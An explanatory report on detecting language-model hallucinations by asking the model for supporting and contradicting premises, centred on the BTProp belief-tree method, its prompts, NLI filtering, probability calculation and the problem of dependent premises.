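# Using a language model's own supporting and contradicting premises to judge whether its statements are true

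## Why ask a language model for reasons when checking its statement?

A language model is a computer program that writes text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. Some of what it writes is false, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. One way to catch them is to ask the model whether a statement is true and why, then use its reasons to decide whether to accept its answer. This requires no encyclopaedia, search engine or human expert. However, it is not obvious that the method should work, since the reasons come from the same program that may have produced the error.

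Language models can give specific answers that are wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different incorrect title for his doctoral dissertation. Such errors come partly from the first stage of training, in which a model fits the distribution of its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of that stage. Later training might fix this, but most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

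The obvious way to check a statement is to compare it with a trustworthy source, but this requires a suitable collection of references. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that this requirement excludes most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting. In those cases the model may be the only judge available, though the same paper warns against "using a system that hallucinates to adjudicate hallucination". Kalai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model's error rate in writing text is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting valid text from invalid, so writing valid text is in one sense harder than recognising it. However, their sorting procedure uses the probability the model assigns to the whole text, not its answer to a question, and they draw the invalid examples at random. Judging its own most plausible mistakes is probably harder for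 a model.

### The direct check

The simplest check consists of the words "True or False?" followed by the statement. Before a language model produces its next word, it computes a probability for every candidate word. The user reads off the probabilities of "True" and "False", ignores the rest, and rescales the two so that they sum to one:

$$\text{confidence score} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

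If "True" has probability 0.72 and "False" 0.18, the score is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.8. The format goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which the model received a question (who was the first president of the United States), a proposed answer (George Washington) and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of score as input to its method, BTProp, which builds a tree of related statements around the statement being tested. Papers in this field often call the score, or the plain true-or-false verdict, the model's "belief", a term that doesn't imply a mental state here.

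A score of this kind can be wrong for a single statement, as when a true statement gets 0.1 or a false one gets 0.9. Scores can also be miscalibrated as a group, meaning that the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of all statements scored 0.8 are true. If only 60% are, the model is overconfident. One false statement scored 0.8 doesn't prove miscalibration, because about one in five statements with that score would be false even if the model were well calibrated.

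How well calibrated current models are depends heavily on the task, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. In an image test, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found its average stated confidence within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, although most models from the month before were overconfident, by up to 29 points. In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's model reported a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. The gap was much larger in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the Ultra version of the model pick 100 open conjectures that it rated at least 50% likely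 to settle. Its mean estimate was 61.7%, and its success rate was 10.3%. This selection exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the problems a model rates highly will include ones it has overrated. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration either, since the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated. All four studies used confidence stated by the models in words or numbers, so they bear only indirectly on scores from word probabilities.

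Miscalibration is sometimes easy to repair. In the 2022 experiments, further training on human feedback left models very poorly calibrated, and a single adjustment that flattens the probabilities (a "temperature" of 2.5) largely fixed this on three evaluations. Applied to the two words "True" and "False", that adjustment turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.86. But it never changes the order of the scores, which matters most for catching hallucinations. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give an extreme example in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. If a model is right 80% of the time and every answer gets a score of 0.8, the scores are perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

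Researchers therefore also measure how well a score separates true statements from false ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false statement as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 50%, and so does the constant score of 0.8. As a user flags more statements as suspect, recall (the share of all hallucinations that are flagged) rises and precision (the share of flagged statements that are hallucinations) tends to fall. AUC-PR summarises precision over this whole range. Guessing gives an AUC-PR roughly equal to the proportion of hallucinations in the dataset, so 40% is poor if half the statements are false but good if a tenth are.

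Asking a model directly whether its answer is true can be a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues tested an open reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, on 1,500 short factual questions. The model's stated probability and its True/False score had AUROCs of only 56% and 60%, because nearly all the scores were at the extremes whether or not the answer was right. A score based on agreement among 16 sampled answers reached 82.5%, so the model's behaviour evidently contained information about correctness that direct questions did not bring out.

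The remaining fault is inconsistency, which appears only when one compares scores. A model can give a set of scores that no single view of the world would justify. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 70b, an older model, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?". Newer models still have trouble with stacked negations ("it is not the case that X is not Y"). *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was consistent on only half of such cases, compared with 86% for ordinary propositional logic.

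Subtler failures arise when one probability depends on another. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models problems such as whether a textile plant will close, given reports from newspapers of uncertain reliability. Suppose a newspaper is careful with probability 0.258, and the plant closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the value calculated from its other answers. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than two percentage points on average. Three other models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro) showed larger gaps that persisted when he reworded the questions. He found almost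 no errors with the simpler check of whether the probabilities of all the alternatives sum to one.

### What a conflict between scores can reveal

Inconsistency is a nuisance to anyone who wants to rely on a single score, but it is also a clue. Hou and colleagues introduce their method with a statement about stars, namely that a star's mass and energy determine its temperature. They treat the statement as true and suppose that the model gives it a score of only 0.1. The model then generates two related statements, a true one that follows from the statement about the star and a false one that contradicts it. If the model scores the true one high and the false one low, the three scores fit together badly, and raising the 0.1 removes the misfit. The user has found a mistake without looking anything up. (The scores in this example are assumptions for the sake of illustration, not measurements.)

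If the truth of one statement guarantees the truth of another, the first entails the second, and the second follows from the first. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but not the reverse. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Researchers sort pairs of sentences automatically with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

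The statement about the star could be false even though the model scored its two neighbours correctly, so Hou and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call it a logical inconsistency. False statements can have true consequences. For example, "Madrid is the capital of Portugal" entails that Portugal has a capital. Two contradictory statements can also both be false, as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" are. The neighbours still provide evidence. A true statement has only true consequences, whereas a false one has some of each, so finding a true consequence counts mildly in a statement's favour. BTProp's calculation allows for this by giving a false statement an even chance of having a true consequence. The conflict is sharper when a model gives a high score to a statement and an even higher one to something that contradicts it, because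 those two scores cannot both be right.

This approach assumes that the scores of the related statements are informative. The argument for that assumption is that language models handle relations between statements better than they recall isolated facts. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that cannot say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died. Told that he lived from 1889 to 1977, the model may well work out his age and recognise that he cannot have lived in the 21st century. The paper also applies the idea to training. A small model, Llama-2-7B, generated statements along with their implications and contradictions, selected the most probable logically consistent set, and was trained on it. Its accuracy at judging claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5%, compared with 77.5%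 without the selection step. The experiment concerns retraining rather than checking a single statement, but it suggests that resolving conflicts adds something beyond generating more text.

Potash provides more recent and more direct evidence. In all seven models he tested, larger gaps between the direct answer and the sum of its parts went with larger errors against the known correct probability. Answers with a large gap had two to five times the error of answers with a small one. Some of this is arithmetic, since at least one of two conflicting numbers must be wrong. The error was mostly in the direct answer for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but mostly in the parts for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A rule that always adjusts the direct answer to fit the related ones would therefore help with Gemini and do damage with the other two. The samples are small, and his problems supply their evidence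 in the prompt instead of testing what a model has retained from training. Still, the star example is easy to resolve only because it stipulates that the related scores are correct, and in practice we can't tell from a conflict alone which score is wrong.

### Reasons for one side or for both

One way to get the related statements is to split a compound claim into its parts. Another is to ask the model for alternative versions of a date or a name. This report covers a third way, asking the model for reasons.

 

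A premise here is a statement that the model offers as a reason. A supporting premise is a reason to think the target statement is true, and a contradicting premise is a reason to think it is false. Some premises settle whether the target is true, but many only make it more or less likely.

A user can ask for reasons in two ways. With a one-sided prompt, the user asks only for reasons for the verdict the model has just given, which are supporting premises if the verdict is "true" and contradicting premises if it is "false". BTProp gets its premises this way. With a two-sided prompt, the user asks for reasons for both "true" and "false", as in Maieutic Prompting (2022). In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), the model writes explanations once assuming a claim is true and once assuming it is false, and an NLI model compares them. If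 the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct capital well names Canberra under both assumptions. A less certain model gives mixed explanations, citing Sydney's prominence under one assumption and Canberra's status under the other.

The reasons a model gives for the same claim can themselves be false or irrelevant. Suppose a model has answered "true" and, when the user asks why, writes that the Australian parliament sits in Sydney. That would be a good reason if it were true, but it is false. The model might instead write that Sydney has a famous opera house, which is true but irrelevant. Checking whether a premise is true is separate from checking whether it is relevant, and a high confidence score helps only with the first.

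Premises that look sound may still depend on the model's verdict. If the same model had answered "false", it might have produced equally fluent reasons for that answer and scored them just as highly. In that case the premises add no evidence beyond the verdict, and a calculation that treats them as independent evidence counts one judgment several times.

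## How does the prompt turn a verdict into supporting or contradicting premises?

In BTProp, Hou and colleagues first have the model try to split the target statement into separate factual claims, before it generates any reasons. One of their examples is the false statement that water freezes at temperatures as low as −40°C at the top of Mount Everest, where the air pressure is much lower than at sea level. This splits into a true claim about air pressure and a false one about freezing. The claims together are equivalent to the original statement, so their relation to it needs no further test. Hou and colleagues split only the target statement because they assume that every statement generated later contains a single fact.

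For each part, or for the whole statement if it does not split, the model then chooses between giving reasons and producing corrected versions. To correct a statement, it turns the statement into a question, answers the question several times, and rewrites the statement to match each answer. One rewritten version of the Everest claim puts the freezing point at −2°C. In another example, the model replaces the dates 1941–2006 for the Nigerian historian Adiele Afigbo with three alternatives, which all give 1937 as the year of birth but differ on the year of death. Hou and colleagues assign every corrected version a confidence score of 1 without asking the model, because it has just offered that version as true, so all three pairs of dates score 1 even though at most one can be right.

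The instructions for this choice are to prefer reasons wherever they are easy to find, and to alter details when the statement contains a particular name, number or date. "Eating a balanced diet improves overall health" gets reasons. Statements about Tolstoy's authorship of *War and Peace* and the height of Mount Everest get altered versions, and one about the boiling point of water at sea level gets both. This division is sensible because general physics explains why water boils at the temperature it does, while little supports a claim about a mountain's height apart from the measurement itself. The division also means that premises contribute little to checking isolated facts such as birthdays.

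### Two prompts in sequence

When the model chooses reasons, BTProp always uses a supporting prompt first and may then use a contradicting prompt. The supporting prompt opens with "Is the following statement true or false?" The model is then to give several supporting premises if it answers "true", or write that no supporting premises apply if it answers "false".

Worked examples in the prompt show the model what to do. In one, the target statement is "Renewable energy sources will lead to a decrease in global greenhouse gas emissions" and the verdict is "true". Two premises follow: renewable sources produce electricity without emitting carbon dioxide, and wider use of them reduces reliance on fossil fuels. In another, the target statement is "Eating carrots improves night vision", the verdict is "false", and no premises follow.

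BTProp sends the contradicting prompt only after a "false" verdict, since a "true" verdict ends the process. This prompt has the model judge the statement again from scratch and give contradicting premises if its answer is "false". The carrot example now includes reasons, while the renewable energy example has none. The reasons are that the belief comes from Second World War propaganda, not science, and that carrots, though rich in vitamin A, do not improve night vision beyond normal levels.

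The contradicting prompt, at least as printed in the paper, contains an error. If "the statement is false", it instructs the model to write the verdict "True" and note that no contradicting premises apply. The worked examples make clear that the condition should be that the statement is true. A model would probably follow the examples, but one that followed the instruction literally would write "True" under a statement it had judged false and give no reasons.

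Even without the slip, the two prompts can produce different verdicts, because their wording and examples differ and a language model's answers can vary between attempts. Hou and colleagues don't report what happens then, so what follows is an inference from the templates. If the model answers "false" to the supporting prompt and "true" to the contradicting prompt, it gives no premises either time, and the statement seems to end up with none. Unless the model has also produced corrected versions, BTProp can then judge the statement only by its own confidence score.

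The order of the prompts also favours supporting premises, because the model gives them after one "true" but gives contradicting premises only after two "false" verdicts in a row. If the model were undecided about a statement and each prompt independently returned "false" half the time, it would give supporting premises in 50% of cases, contradicting premises in 25% and none in 25%. Real verdicts on the same statement are surely more alike than this, so these figures exaggerate the effect. But the bias is largest for statements the model is undecided about, which are also the ones where a check would be most useful. A single prompt that asked for a verdict and the reasons for it would remove the bias.

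The confidence score comes from a separate question, the bare "True or False?" described earlier, and it can disagree with the verdict in the premise prompts. In one of the paper's trees, the model gives a score of 0.99 to the claim that water can freeze slightly below 0°C at higher elevations. But the claim has contradicting premises beneath it, so the model must have answered "false" to both premise prompts. In another tree, a statement about the limited adoption of Linux has a score of 0.37 but received supporting premises, which implies a verdict of "true". These disagreements help the method work. If the verdict always matched the score, a false statement with a high score would get only supporting premises, and BTProp would have less chance of correcting it.

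### Why a premise has to stand alone

Both prompts require each premise to be clear, directly relevant to the target statement, and written with full names instead of pronouns. These rules matter because BTProp judges each premise without including the others. The model scores the premise with the question "True or False?", and an NLI model compares it with the statement above it.

A premise such as "He studied there for three years" would be useless under these conditions, since nobody could judge whether it was true without knowing who "he" was and where "there" was. A surname alone might not be enough either, because it could fit several people. Hou and colleagues also replace pronouns in target statements. One of their datasets contains a generated biography of John Russell Reynolds with a sentence that begins "He was born in London", and they have a model replace the pronoun with his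 full name before any checking starts. Premises also need to be clear, because one that is true in one sense and false in another can get a high score for the wrong sense.

The paper's examples show that a premise can obey these rules and still be awkward to judge. The premise about carrots claims that they are rich in vitamin A, that healthy vision requires the vitamin, and that carrots do not improve night vision beyond normal levels. BTProp never splits premises, so a low score for this one wouldn't show which of the three claims caused it. Another premise, about invasive species, begins with "Studies show that" but names no study.

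### The entailment filter

A premise that satisfies the prompt must still pass a test by the NLI model. Entailment may hold in only one direction, so BTProp runs the model twice for each premise, once from the statement to the premise and once in reverse. The two labels together determine the relation between the statement and the premise. In the table, the statement is "Rex is a dog".

| From statement to premise | From premise to statement | Relation | Example of a premise |
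|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | equivalence | Rex belongs to the dog species |
| entailment | neutral | entailment | Rex is an animal |
| neutral | entailment | reverse entailment | Rex is a poodle |
| contradiction in at least one direction | (either column) | contradiction | Rex is a cat |
| neutral | neutral | none: BTProp discards the premise | Rex barks |

The last row shows the difficulty. Neither sentence guarantees the other, since seals bark too and some dogs never do, yet most people would accept "Rex barks" as a good reason to think that Rex is a dog.

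The same thing happens with the paper's example of a supporting premise, "Renewable energy sources produce electricity without emitting carbon dioxide". This premise does not entail the statement that renewable energy will reduce global emissions, because emissions could still rise if, for instance, new wind and solar plants only met additional demand while coal plants kept running. The statement does not entail the premise either, because renewable energy could reduce emissions while emitting some carbon dioxide, as long as it emitted less than the fuels it replaced. Under strict logic, both directions are neutral, so BTProp should discard this premise even though it is an example in BTProp's prompt.

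That the belief about carrots began as wartime propaganda is a reason to distrust it, but propaganda is sometimes true, so this premise is also neutral in both directions. The premise that carrots do not improve night vision beyond normal levels does contradict the statement, at least for a person whose vision is normal to begin with, but only by more or less denying it outright. The prompt requires only relevance, while the filter requires something close to proof, and the premises most likely to pass the filter are those that restate the statement or its denial. A restatement adds little evidence, because a model that is wrong about the statement will probably be wrong about the paraphrase too.

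People avoid this problem in ordinary arguments by leaving assumptions unstated. The renewable energy premise would come much closer to entailing its conclusion with the added assumption that renewable plants will replace enough fossil fuel to outweigh any growth in emissions elsewhere. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) tries to supply such missing steps automatically. It translates premises and claims into logical formulas, then determines how they are related using a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Its experiments compare the original arguments with versions that add a single intermediate premise or a chain of up to five. BTProp has no comparable step. It also tests each premise individually, so it could discard two premises that prove a statement only in combination. If BTProp did add the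 missing assumption, the model would have to judge that too, which is the hardest part of the renewable energy question.

In practice the filter may be more lenient than strict logic, because NLI models learn from human judgments about ordinary sentences. Some researchers deliberately define the labels loosely. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) has its judge, a language model, choose "entailment" if the second text is "most likely true" given the first. "Rex barks" would probably pass that test, and the renewable energy premise might. Hou and colleagues describe their NLI model only as "off-the-shelf", so it is hard to predict which premises it accepts. Leniency is a problem because the probability calculation treats the labels as logical relations, so a premise that merely makes a statement likely would count as one that guarantees it.

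The NLI model also decides whether a premise supports or contradicts the statement, regardless of how the prompt labelled it. In the Linux example, the statement is that adoption of Linux has been relatively limited compared with Windows and macOS. The language model's "supporting" premises were that Linux runs a large share of the world's servers and is the foundation of Android. Both scored 0.99, and both suggest that Linux is widespread. Hou and colleagues report that these premises contradicted the statement and lowered its already low probability, although the dataset labels the statement true. They blame the vagueness of the statement, since adoption on personal computers differs from adoption on servers. That is fair, but the language model also gave reasons against a statement it was asked to support. The NLI filter detected this mismatch, which in this case made the result worse.

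### Later variants

Hou and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper, in June 2024, that better ways of prompting for premises might exist, and left the search for them to future work. The version published in 2025 keeps the same prompting procedure and repeats the remark. Several later methods also use related statements or reasons, but they differ more in the task than in the wording of the prompt.

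One alternative is to drop the initial verdict. *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model explain several times why a claim is true, whether or not it would have called the claim true. The method then measures how much the explanations overlap. For $M$ explanations $T_1, \dots, T_M$, the score is the average overlap over all pairs:

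$$R = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j<k} \text{Jaccard}(T_j, T_k)$$

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two explanations contain eight distinct words in total and share four, their similarity is 0.5. A model's repeated explanations are presumably more similar when it has learned the reason than when it makes one up. This measure avoids the problem with the filter because an explanation doesn't have to entail anything to count. But a popular misconception could also score well, because a model may give the same wrong explanation every time. The paper uses an NLI model for a separate signal, the strength of the contradiction between altered versions of a claim and the original answer.

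*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) replaces reasons with questions about neighbouring facts. It estimates whether a model's correct answer belongs to a coherent body of knowledge, given that the model also answers those questions correctly. This requires an answer key for the neighbouring questions, so the method is better suited to diagnosing a model than to checking a new statement without outside sources. Like BTProp, *ART* (2026) builds a tree under a claim, but its tree contains both supporting and attacking arguments, so the claim still has arguments when two verdicts disagree. *ART* also compares arguments in pairs instead of relying on entailment labels.

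## How do premises change the estimated probability that a statement is true?

Once the NLI model has labelled the premises, BTProp must combine the scores and the logical relations into one estimate for the target statement. Averaging the scores would ignore the logic, while applying the logic strictly would let a single wrong score determine the result. Maieutic Prompting searches for the set of true-or-false labels that fits best overall, a problem called weighted satisfiability. BTProp, by Hou and colleagues, instead works with probabilities throughout, using a hidden Markov tree, a model from signal processing.

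### Hidden truth and observed scores

A hidden Markov tree represents each statement with a hidden variable for whether it is true and an observed variable for its confidence score. Under the tree's assumptions, a score depends only on whether its own statement is true, and the truth of a premise depends only on the truth of the statement above it. The calculation gives the probability that the target statement is true given the scores, called its posterior probability.

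The estimate starts from a prior, the probability assigned to a statement being true before considering any scores. Hou and colleagues set it to 0.5 for every statement, although two of their three datasets contain very unequal numbers of true and false statements. A different prior would multiply the odds of every target statement by the same factor, which would shift the estimates without changing their order. The choice therefore doesn't affect which statements look most suspect, but it is a reason not to read a result of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the statement is true.

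Emission probabilities describe how often true statements get a score in a given range, and how often false ones do. To estimate them, Hou and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo score statements already known to be true or false, taken from 120 biography examples. They then sorted the scores into five ranges and counted the true and false statements in each. The last row below combines the two rows above it with the prior of 0.5, and is not in the paper.

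| Confidence score | under 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a true statement gets it | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| How often a false statement gets it | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Probability that the statement is true | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

For a score of 0.95, the probability that a statement is true is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.32), or 0.67. The published text mistakenly assigns the 0.65 for this score to false statements, while the table assigns it to true ones. The table must be right, since otherwise high confidence would be evidence that a statement is false.

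Hou and colleagues criticise earlier methods for treating the scores as calibrated, so they use the table to correct them. A score of 0.95 becomes 0.67, and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.38, because false statements in the sample got scores between 0.7 and 0.9 more often than true ones did. Only a score of at least 0.9 counts in a statement's favour.

Transition probabilities describe how the truth of a statement constrains the truth of a premise. Hou and colleagues set them to 0 or 1 when logic determines whether the premise is true, and to 0.5 otherwise.

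| Relation | Premise is true, if the statement is true | Premise is true, if the statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 1 | 0 |
| The statement entails the premise | 1 | 0.5 |
| The premise entails the statement | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 0.5 |

A compound statement that the model has split into parts needs a different rule, because only the parts together are equivalent to it. The statement can be true only if every part is true. When it is false, at least one part must be false, and Hou and colleagues treat every such combination of true and false parts as equally likely. With two parts, there are three possible combinations in that case, each with probability 1/3.

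### The calculation

The algorithm starts with the statements at the bottom of the tree and works upwards. For each statement $u$ it computes two numbers, one on the assumption that $u$ is true ($z = 1$) and one on the assumption that it is false ($z = 0$). Each number, $\beta(z, u)$, is the probability of seeing the scores that the model actually gave to $u$ and everything below it:

$$\beta(z,u) = p(S_u \mid Z_u = z) \sum_{Z_{C(u)}} p(Z_{C(u)} \mid Z_u = z) \prod_{v \in C(u)} \beta(Z_v, v)$$

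Here $S_u$ is the score of $u$, $Z_u$ is its truth value, and $C(u)$ is the set of statements directly below it. The first factor is the emission probability. The sum runs over every combination of true and false for the statements below, and weights each combination by its transition probability. A statement at the bottom of the tree has nothing below it, so its $\beta$ is just its emission probability. At the top, where the target statement has the index 0, the equal priors cancel and the posterior probability is

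$$p(Z_0 = 1 \mid \text{all scores}) = \frac{\beta(1,0)}{\beta(0,0) + \beta(1,0)}$$

Hou and colleagues simplify the calculation for premises by assuming that the premises under a statement are independent once the truth of that statement is fixed, so each premise contributes a separate factor. The effect is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false.

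Suppose a contradicting premise has a score of 0.95. True statements get such a score with probability 0.65, and false ones with probability 0.32. If the original statement is true, the premise must be false, so the probability of the score is 0.32. If the original statement is false, the premise is equally likely to be true or false, so the probability is halfway between 0.65 and 0.32, or 0.485. The premise therefore multiplies the odds that the original statement is true by 0.32 / 0.485, or 0.66. The same method gives the other factors below for a premise that has no premises of its own.

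| Relation | Premise scored under 0.2 | Premise scored 0.7 to 0.9 | Premise scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 0.40 | 0.62 | 2.03 |
| The statement entails the premise | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.34 |
| The premise entails the statement | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.52 |
| Contradiction | 1.43 | 1.24 | 0.66 |

A contradicting premise with a score under 0.2 raises the odds that the statement is true by a factor of 0.30 / 0.21, or 1.43. This makes sense, because the model has rated a reason against the statement as probably false. More surprisingly, the middle column shows that a contradicting premise scored at 0.8 also raises the odds, even though that score appears to mean the premise is likely true. This happens because a score of 0.8 is mild evidence of falsehood in the emission table.

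All the factors are modest because the user knows only a premise's score, not whether it is true, and about a third of false statements also get the highest scores. If a contradicting premise were certainly true, it would reduce the odds that the statement is true to zero.

The value of 0.5 in the transition table weakens contradicting premises further. BTProp uses these premises only when the model has judged the statement false, and the model is supposed to give true reasons. When the statement really is false, probably more than half of the contradicting premises are true. If 90% were true, one that the model is confident in would multiply the statement's odds of being true by 0.52 instead of 0.66.

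The zeros are doubtful for the opposite reason, because the NLI model can mistake tension between two sentences for a contradiction. If a true statement had a 10% chance of having a true premise labelled as contradicting it, the factor would be 0.73. *FactReasoner* (2025) uses a similar kind of model to check claims against retrieved texts. It allows for doubt about the relation by attaching to each link the probability that its language model gives to the label "entailment" or "contradiction". Neither method measures how good a reason is, which is the subject of work on argument strength.

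### The Everest example

The first example uses only the false part of the Everest statement, the claim that water can freeze at temperatures as low as −40°C at the summit. The model gives this claim a confidence score of at least 0.9, so its estimated probability starts at 0.67. The model also generates two contradicting premises. One is that lower pressure can reduce the boiling point of water but not its freezing point, and the other is that low pressure doesn't alter the chemical properties that determine the freezing point. Both premises also have scores of at least 0.9, and each multiplies the odds by 0.66. The last row adds a hypothetical third premise.

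| Confident contradicting premises | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.03 | 0.67 |
| one | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| two | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| three | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The two premises are just enough to change the answer from "probably true" to "probably false". If the model had instead given two premises that entail the claim, with the same confidence, each would have multiplied the odds by 1.52, and the probability would have risen to 0.82.

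The tree also contains a corrected version of the claim, with −2°C in place of −40°C. Hou and colleagues give corrected versions their own emission values, 0.8 if the version is true and 0.2 if it is false. If the NLI model labels the two temperatures as contradictory, the corrected version multiplies the original claim's odds by 0.4 (0.2 / 0.5) and lowers its probability from 0.47 to 0.26. The corrected version therefore has more influence than both premises together. But it is also false, because water at the summit still freezes at almost exactly 0°C.

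The original statement, with both its parts, is harder to overturn because it and the claim about air pressure both have high scores of their own. Under the paper's rules, the two parts without any premises would give the whole statement a probability of 0.83. The two contradicting premises lower this to 0.74, and the corrected version lowers it to 0.56, so the false statement is still rated slightly more likely true than false. BTProp may flag it anyway, because Hou and colleagues compare statements with one another instead of using a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Where they need a yes-or-no decision, they choose the cut-off that works best on the dataset.

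The paper's introductory example about the temperature of stars has a similar outcome. The true statement has a score of 0.1, which gives it an initial estimated probability of 0.29. A consequence scored 0.9 multiplies the odds by 1.34, and a contradictory statement scored 0.1 multiplies them by 1.43. Together they raise the estimate to 0.43, which is closer to the truth, but it would take another consequence with a similarly high score to bring it just above 0.5.

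### Premises that repeat each other

Multiplying one factor per premise is correct only if the premises are independent given whether the statement is true. *Split the Labor* (2026) combines sources by the same rule, adding logarithms instead of multiplying, and notes that two independent sources that agree provide twice the evidence of one. Two premises from the same model are rarely independent. The two in the Everest example make nearly the same point, that low pressure does not change the freezing point. If the second were only a paraphrase of the first, the correct probability would be 0.57. Counting the paraphrase as a separate premise would wrongly lower it below 0.5, and counting ten paraphrases would lower it to 0.03.

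Premises that paraphrase the statement distort the estimate even more. The NLI model would label such a premise as equivalent, so a high score would multiply the odds by 2.03, exactly as the statement's own score does. If the language model confidently gave the same answer to two wordings of a question, the probability would rise from 0.67 to 0.80, and a third wording would raise it to 0.89.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) makes the same assumption in a tree of evidence about consciousness, calling it unrealistic but using it to keep the computation manageable. The paper cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that rely on one wire report would be better, but not as good as two separate investigations. Most premises from a single model are probably like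 those two newspapers, because they make different claims but the same training produced both the claims and the scores.

How much such partly dependent evidence is worth depends on the correlation between the errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for errors that follow a normal distribution. If $k$ reports have errors with correlation $\rho$, they are worth as much as

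$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5. Applied as a rough guide to the Everest claim, this means that three confident contradicting premises would lower its probability only to 0.52, not to 0.37.

Shao and colleagues also computed exact values for reports that are either true or false, which is closer to what BTProp handles. Each report in their artificial problems was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source provided as much evidence as 1.70 independent reports when the correlation was 0.3, and as much as 1.27 when it was 0.6. So even a weak correlation between premises removes much of the value of adding more.

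One remedy is to count related evidence only once. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, groups items that share a source, such as several web pages quoting one report, and keeps one item per group. But this can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues told four current models to count only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability when the reports were independent. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

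It is also unclear what would count as a separate source in BTProp. If the model is the source, the rule leaves one premise per statement and makes most of the tree useless, but if every premise is its own source, the rule changes nothing. One compromise is to limit the total weight of the premises. *Illusions of Confidence?* does something similar by multiplying the scores for $m$ neighbouring facts and taking the $m$-th root, which stops the number of neighbours from affecting the result too much. A similar root in BTProp would count ten paraphrases as one premise, but it would also count ten independent reasons as one. Estimating the correlation between premises would be better, but it requires a set of premises that someone has already checked.

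### Errors that are not sporadic

The premises may not be independent, and their scores can also share errors. Hou and colleagues expect a large tree to correct most mistakes if the errors in the scores are "sporadic", meaning scattered more or less at random. Correct scores will then tend to outweigh the occasional wrong one. But if the model has a systematic misconception, it can affect the statement, the choice of premises and their scores. For example, a model that wrongly associated thin air with a much lower freezing point might offer two supporting premises for the −40°C claim, both with high confidence. The calculation would then raise the false claim's estimated probability to 0.82, just as it would for a true claim.

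There is good evidence that many errors are of this persistent kind. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defined an error as self-consistent if a model gave an equivalent wrong answer in its default response and in all 15 further samples. The study counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. These models are now old, so the results don't establish how common self-consistent errors are today. The results do suggest that increasing model size alone mostly removes inconsistent errors, which are the ones a belief tree is best suited to correct.

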